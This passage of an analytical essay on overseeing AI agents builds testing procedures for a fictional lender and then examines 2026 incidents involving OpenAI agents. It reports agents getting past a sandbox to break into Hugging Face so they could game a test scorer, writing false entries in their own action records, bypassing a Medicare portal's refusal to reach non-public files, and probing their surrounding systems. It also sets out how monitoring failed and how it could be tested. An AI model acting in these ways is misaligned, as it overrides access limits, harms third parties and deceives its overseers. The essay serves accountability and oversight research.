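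McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress carried out few patrols because it preferred alarms, often for good reasons. Many people had taken the small number of patrols as a sign that Congress was neglecting oversight. A patrol misses most violations because it covers only a small sample, and it spends time on conduct that nobody objects to. An alarm directs attention to problems that matter to someone.

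At the lender, customers' complaints are the closest equivalent to a fire alarm. They take little effort to collect and can reveal harms the lender never thought of. But a complaint usually comes after the freeze, and customers won't complain about a bias they can't see. Software can raise an alarm earlier, for example when the agent's summary doesn't match the payment record, but only for problems it has been programmed to detect.

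Reviewing a random sample of proposals is the equivalent of a police patrol. It stops few individual harms, but it can reveal problems that set off no alarm and shows how common they are.

The earlier calculation can be extended to compare these approaches. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the reviewer examines only 60 proposals a day, which gives her eight minutes for each. Suppose this raises her chances of recognising a harmful proposal and of doing so in time to 0.9 each, while the other two probabilities stay at 0.9. She then stops about 66 per cent of the harmful proposals selected for her, and the lender lets the rest through.

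| Arrangement | Harmful proposals stopped, out of 20 | Harmful proposals that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 300 | 4.9 | 15.1 |
| Review a random 60 | 2.6 | 17.4 |
| Review 60 flagged by an alarm that catches 80% of harmful proposals | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Review 60 flagged by an alarm that catches 30% | 3.9 | 16.1 |
| Block 8 of the 20 with a limit, then review everything else as before | 10.9 | 9.1 |
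| Block 8 with a limit, then use the better alarm | 14.3 | 5.7 |
| Don't let the agent propose adverse action | 20 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the alarm beats reviewing everything if it catches more than about 37 per cent of harmful proposals. To find out how many it misses, the lender needs to review a random sample of the proposals the alarm doesn't flag, so it should keep some patrols even if it relies mainly on alarms. After a week of reviewing 60 random proposals a day, for example, the reviewer would have recognised about 16 harmful ones, which is enough to show that the problem isn't rare.

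#### Refusing deployment

The last row of the table looks best because it counts only one kind of harm. Employees would have to propose freezes themselves, and they would make mistakes too. Some accounts that need freezing might also stay open longer.

Refusal is still the right choice if a harm is serious, hard to undo and unlikely to be noticed in time. It can apply to only some of the agent's tasks. The lender could let the agent draft reminders, which an employee can easily correct, but not send accounts to debt collection.

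The law may sometimes require refusal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, although one that only services existing loans may not be. No court has confirmed this reading of the Act, and most of the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet.

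A lender also shouldn't deploy an agent it can't oversee and hope that a regulator will catch the problems. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators who only monitor agents intermittently don't have suitable tools to oversee them and intervene in their actions when necessary. An annual inspection could find that the lender had wrongly frozen thousands of accounts, but too late for most of the affected customers.

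### A test of each person's power

The lender's policy may give someone the power to stop a freeze, but that doesn't show that the power works. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish between controls that are documented, controls that researchers see in operation, and controls that change the outcome. Only the last kind protects a customer. They also suggest following a single action from the permission behind it to the point where someone can challenge it. The procedure below uses the same idea, but has the people responsible use their powers on a real account.

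1. **Choose the actions.** List everything the agent can do outside its own software and whom each action affects, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. Select the most harmful actions and those that are hardest to undo. For the lender, these might be freezing an account and sending it to debt collection.
2. **Name the people.** For each action, write down who can inspect it, who can stop it and who can reverse it on every shift, including when the usual person is away. If nobody can supply a name, the test has already failed.
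3. **Set up a real account.** Ask an employee to volunteer an account with real money and no missed payments, and agree how to protect her from any loss. A simulated account may not reveal whether the live system obeys a rejection.
4. **Introduce a harmful proposal.** Do this at a busy time without warning the reviewer. Insert the proposal where the agent's own proposals enter the system, because putting it directly on her screen would hide any route that skips her.
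5. **Check what happened to the account.** Look at the account itself, since the reviewer's screen may say "rejected" while the freeze goes ahead.
6. **Let one freeze take effect.** Then have the volunteer complain as an ordinary customer, using only what a customer would know, and measure how long it takes someone to undo everything that followed from the freeze.

The table shows what each person at the lender might have to do.

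| Role | Inspect | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Find the clean payment record behind the agent's summary | Reject the proposal, so that the account stays open | Report a mistaken approval and get it corrected the same day |
| Compliance officer | Get a week's freezes and the agent's reasoning without relying on its developers to select them | Suspend all new freezes | Have a whole group of wrongful freezes lifted |
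| Engineer on call | See what the agent is doing now | Revoke its permission at three in the morning, including for actions already waiting | Restore accounts from records the agent can't change |
| Complaints handler | Find the freeze from the customer's name and account number | Hold back a referral to debt collection while looking into it | Unfreeze the account and withdraw any report to a credit agency |

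Before the test begins, the lender should set a time limit for each task based on when the harm would occur. If a customer's rent is due the next morning, a complaints handler who takes three days has failed, even if three days is normal for the department. A person also fails if she needs permission from someone the policy doesn't mention. That other person really holds the power, so the lender should test them next.

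One success shows that a control can work, but not that it usually does. If the reviewer stops 20 planted proposals out of 20, the lender can say with 95 per cent confidence only that she misses fewer than about 14 per cent. She would have to stop 59 in a row to bring that figure below 5 per cent. If the lender planted three a day, that would take about a month.

The planted proposals also need to resemble real mistakes. The lender can base them on harmful freezes it discovered too late, but it will have no examples of the kinds it has never discovered. Reviewers may be more careful if they know some proposals are tests, so a single month of testing could overstate how well they ordinarily perform. The lender should therefore keep running a few tests permanently.

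Assessors should also check whether reviewers who reject many proposals get worse appraisals, since those reviewers would then have less authority in practice than they appear to have in the test.

The results can replace the invented probabilities in the first calculation. Suppose that, of 60 harmful proposals, 58 reach the reviewer, she recognises 50 as harmful, 20 of them in time, and all 20 of her rejections work. Training her to recognise harmful freezes would help little, because most of the failures happen when she runs out of time. The lender would do better to shorten her queue or delay each freeze by an hour after she approves it.

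The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent, the staffing or the number of proposals. If someone fails to stop or reverse an action, the lender should bar the agent from taking that action until the person responsible can stop or reverse it.

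## Applying the tests to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The lender's agent is invented, but in 2026 OpenAI disclosed several real cases in which its models did things it hadn't intended. In June, an agent took non-public files from an Australian government website. In July, agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. In a third case, OpenAI noticed a new model misbehaving during internal use, withdrew access to it, and later restored limited access under closer monitoring.

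The same questions apply to all three incidents. Who could see what the agents were doing, and who could stop them in time? What, if anything, did people outside the company verify? Who had to answer for the incident, to whom, and with what consequences?

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. To measure the most the models could do, it had turned off, for the test, some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model that the company never intended to release accounted for most of what happened.

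Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They exchanged messages through an internal service that OpenAI hadn't intended for that purpose, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face.

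The main dates are as follows.

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff let the test continue.
- **5 July:** After another alert, staff discover that agents have taken over an internal service. They shut it down and make repairs.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. Agents reach the internet again the next day.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
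- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible.
- **19 to 20 July:** A further alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack. It tells Hugging Face and begins to contain them.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were involved.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and METR publish separate reports.

#### Who could see and stop the agents

Some OpenAI employees had the relevant information well before the attack, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, the staff who investigated the alert also found the message board and traced it to ExploitGym. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the board or understand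 its significance.

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The dates support Axios's reading.

Like the lender's reviewer, OpenAI had to see the problem, recognise it, act in time and act effectively. Its responses failed at different steps. On 27 June, staff saw the activity but didn't recognise that they needed to stop the test. On 5 July, they recognised a serious problem and acted, but their repairs didn't keep the agents off the internet. They contained the agents on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

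OpenAI also took nine days to stop everything. It blocked the test on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It has since begun building tools to halt tests across the company and clarifying who may decide to use them. A company that tests its power to stop its agents, as the lender should, is more likely to find such gaps before an emergency.

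Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, by its own account, cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then, agents had already copied four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face was exercising oversight only of its own servers, since it had no way to stop OpenAI's test.

#### What METR verified

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

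METR also checked whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI provided a much broader set. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it, and estimated that the agents in its records accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message board activity.

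OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed the agents' reason to attack.

METR found that about 7 per cent of the records it reviewed contained false entries that agents had deliberately created about their own actions. The entries it noticed were obvious, small-scale tests, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs or periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. A record of an agent's actions is much less useful to an investigator if the agent can alter it.

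METR did not investigate whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, how well OpenAI had investigated it, or whether the planned repairs would work. It also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check the claims in it. METR therefore gives good outside evidence of what the agents did, but very little about how well OpenAI oversaw them.

The account of the alerts and OpenAI's responses to them comes from OpenAI, but much of it is embarrassing to the company, which had little reason to invent a warning it had failed to act on. Hugging Face also confirmed part of the account, because the stolen credentials OpenAI found matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding, but OpenAI had engaged those advisers.

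METR wasn't paid for the investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced what it drafted and redacted, but it stands by its conclusions. A verifier can therefore depend on a company's goodwill even if it doesn't take a fee.

A fuller investigation would examine why the agents behaved this way. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would address its causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's own explanation is that training sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that such probing became more common during one of the relevant training runs. METR's investigation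 didn't cover this.

#### The inquiries in the United States

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

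In September, members of a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee wrote to Altman asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate inquiries from Republicans and Democrats. Stanciuc's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He called it reckless for OpenAI to continue testing after it detected the behaviour.

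Hawley was right to ask about the decision to continue, which is the clearest failure of oversight in OpenAI's account. But he doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December, and his party is about to lose its majority. Democrats will control both chambers and the power to subpoena from 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

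Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will chair the full committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The hearing may or may not cover the Hugging Face attack. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats hadn't decided whether to create a special committee on AI. Senators had therefore asked OpenAI many questions without publishing a judgement.

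### The files on the Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, refused it some information. The agent got around the refusal and accessed both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI says the information consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records.

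Nobody stopped the agent, because nobody noticed. OpenAI discovered the incident only when it reviewed old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. (In Australian time the access took place on 19 June, which makes the delay 83 days.)

Documents that the government later released show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. So for up to 55 of the 84 days, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told the government.

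Faster notification would have let Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, fix the portal about a month earlier, before someone malicious could find the same flaw. It couldn't have prevented the agent's access, which had ended long before OpenAI found out. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to watch the agent while it was running.

The government also lost some time. OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't see it until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

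#### Who checked OpenAI's account

Services Australia checked OpenAI's account of what had happened. It confirmed the flaw with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Its staff also reviewed the portal's logs to see whether the agent had done anything OpenAI hadn't reported. By 18 September, officials were telling their minister that there was no evidence of access to patient-level records.

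That is better evidence than a company's assurance, but Services Australia had its own reasons to hope the incident was minor. It ran the insecure portal and had missed the intrusion for almost three months. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, also helped investigate, which should make the result more reliable. But the government has not released the findings of its wider review, so the public can't compare them with OpenAI's account.

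The check also depended on OpenAI reporting itself. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If many of them, like Services Australia, didn't know about the incidents until OpenAI told them, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has notified every organisation affected.

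#### Who answered to whom

OpenAI apologised in a post on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon apologised again at the hearing. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Altman declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

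This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense. Altman's absence made the occasion less prominent but had little effect on accountability, since someone senior enough to speak for the company answered the questions.

The government had to give an account as well. On 23 November, it released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request by Senator Fatima Payman. They showed that the security chief of Services Australia had planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. There may have been good security reasons for this, but it would have given the company and the agency some control over when the public could start questioning either.

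On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the government's review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one that says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Accepting that recommendation doesn't create a reporting duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the recommendations set no start date for one.

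The government has also promised a regulator with the power to impose penalties and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by AI, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. These measures are unlikely to affect OpenAI's liability for the June incident. Federal police told Parliament that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, went to law enforcement before it knew whom to accuse.

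### The model that OpenAI paused

The third case is less dramatic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests hadn't caught, and it paused access to the model.

OpenAI used these failures to design new tests and improve the model's training. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing. It then restored limited access.

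Here the people who saw the problem worked for an organisation that could stop it, and the organisation did so. The pause came after the failures that prompted it, but in time to prevent more like them. Oversight may not be able to do better than this when a kind of failure is new. That is acceptable only if the first failures do little damage, which is a good reason to start with a few internal users.

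There is much less evidence than in the other cases. OpenAI's summary gives no dates for the pause and mentions no outside check of the failures or the improvements. OpenAI published the account voluntarily, and no forum appears to have required it. The case is therefore closest to that of the man who trades with his own savings and asks a friend to watch his agent, except that a long-running model can also harm people outside the company.

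OpenAI published this account on the day it discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. So one company can oversee a model well in one setting and badly in another. The technical report suggests a reason. OpenAI had monitored its models' reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less during research work such as training and testing. Anyone assessing a company's oversight should therefore ask about each setting where its agents run, including tests the public never sees.

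### The results side by side

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Long-horizon model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the conduct? | Some OpenAI staff, from May; Hugging Face, on its own servers | OpenAI, but it looked only afterwards; Services Australia missed it | OpenAI, during internal use |
| Who could stop it, and when did they? | OpenAI, which contained the agents on 20 July; Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July | OpenAI could have, but nobody did; Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September | OpenAI, which paused access after the first failures |
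| What did outsiders verify? | METR: how the agents behaved and worked together. Hugging Face: the intrusion | Services Australia: the flaw in the portal, and logs of the agent's activity | No outside check in OpenAI's summary |
| What rests mainly on OpenAI's word? | Its responses to the alerts, the causes in training, and whether its repairs work | When it found out, and whether it has found every similar incident | The failures, the pause and the improvements |
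| Who answered to whom? | OpenAI to Hugging Face and the public; senators also demanded answers | OpenAI to a parliamentary committee; the government to Parliament | OpenAI to the public, voluntarily |
| What followed? | OpenAI shut down the models and expanded monitoring; no apparent Senate findings by early December | An apology and 18 accepted recommendations, but no known penalty | Limited access under closer monitoring |
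| Did oversight prevent the harm? | No | No | Not the first failures, but apparently further ones |

OpenAI had to explain itself most in the two cases where its oversight worked worst. Parliaments hold hearings about intrusions but rarely about problems that a company caught early, so this pattern doesn't show that accountability makes oversight worse. The number of hearings and reports about a company is therefore a poor measure of how well it oversees its agents.

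### Whether the later inquiries were themselves oversight

Someone could reply that this treats oversight too narrowly, because oversight can take place after the event. OpenAI studied the Hugging Face attack, found weaknesses, and changed how it trains and runs its models. On this view, the investigation was oversight too.

This is true but incomplete, and the changes were substantial. OpenAI stopped using the research model and its derivatives, extended monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training. It now summons staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

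The later inquiry also uncovered harm that earlier monitoring had missed, including the Medicare incident, which OpenAI might otherwise never have found. In late September, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models review past activity, which is too much for the inquiry to be only an exercise in public relations.

However, the reply doesn't show that oversight was effective for the people already affected. Hugging Face needed someone to stop the agents before 11 July, and changes in August couldn't retrieve the code the agents had already copied. A later inquiry can still be effective oversight of the next incident.

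Even that depends on whether the changes work. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI investigated, identified weaknesses, repaired them and resumed testing. This was also an inquiry after the event that changed how the agents ran, but agents were back on the internet within about a day, and they attacked Hugging Face three days after that.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the designers of the new system had already studied the incident. The claim also doesn't address whether staff would act on an alert. OpenAI received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and its staff let the test continue.

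The reply also lumps together inquiries by bodies with different powers. OpenAI could change its models' training, so its investigation fits the definition of oversight. METR could report what it found but couldn't order changes. The Australian committee could question Kwon in public, and its questions may have encouraged OpenAI to notify people faster, but it couldn't switch off an agent. Calling all three inquiries oversight would hide the fact that only OpenAI had direct control over its agents.

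Outsiders could check the new arrangements much as the lender should test its reviewer. With OpenAI's agreement, an assessor could set off a harmless imitation of the July activity in a test environment, at night and without warning the staff on duty. She could record how long it took someone to notice, whether that person paused the test within the 30 minutes, and whether every agent stopped. Apollo Research plans to study whether OpenAI would notice a model working against it. That study may provide some of this evidence if it covers what the staff do after they notice.
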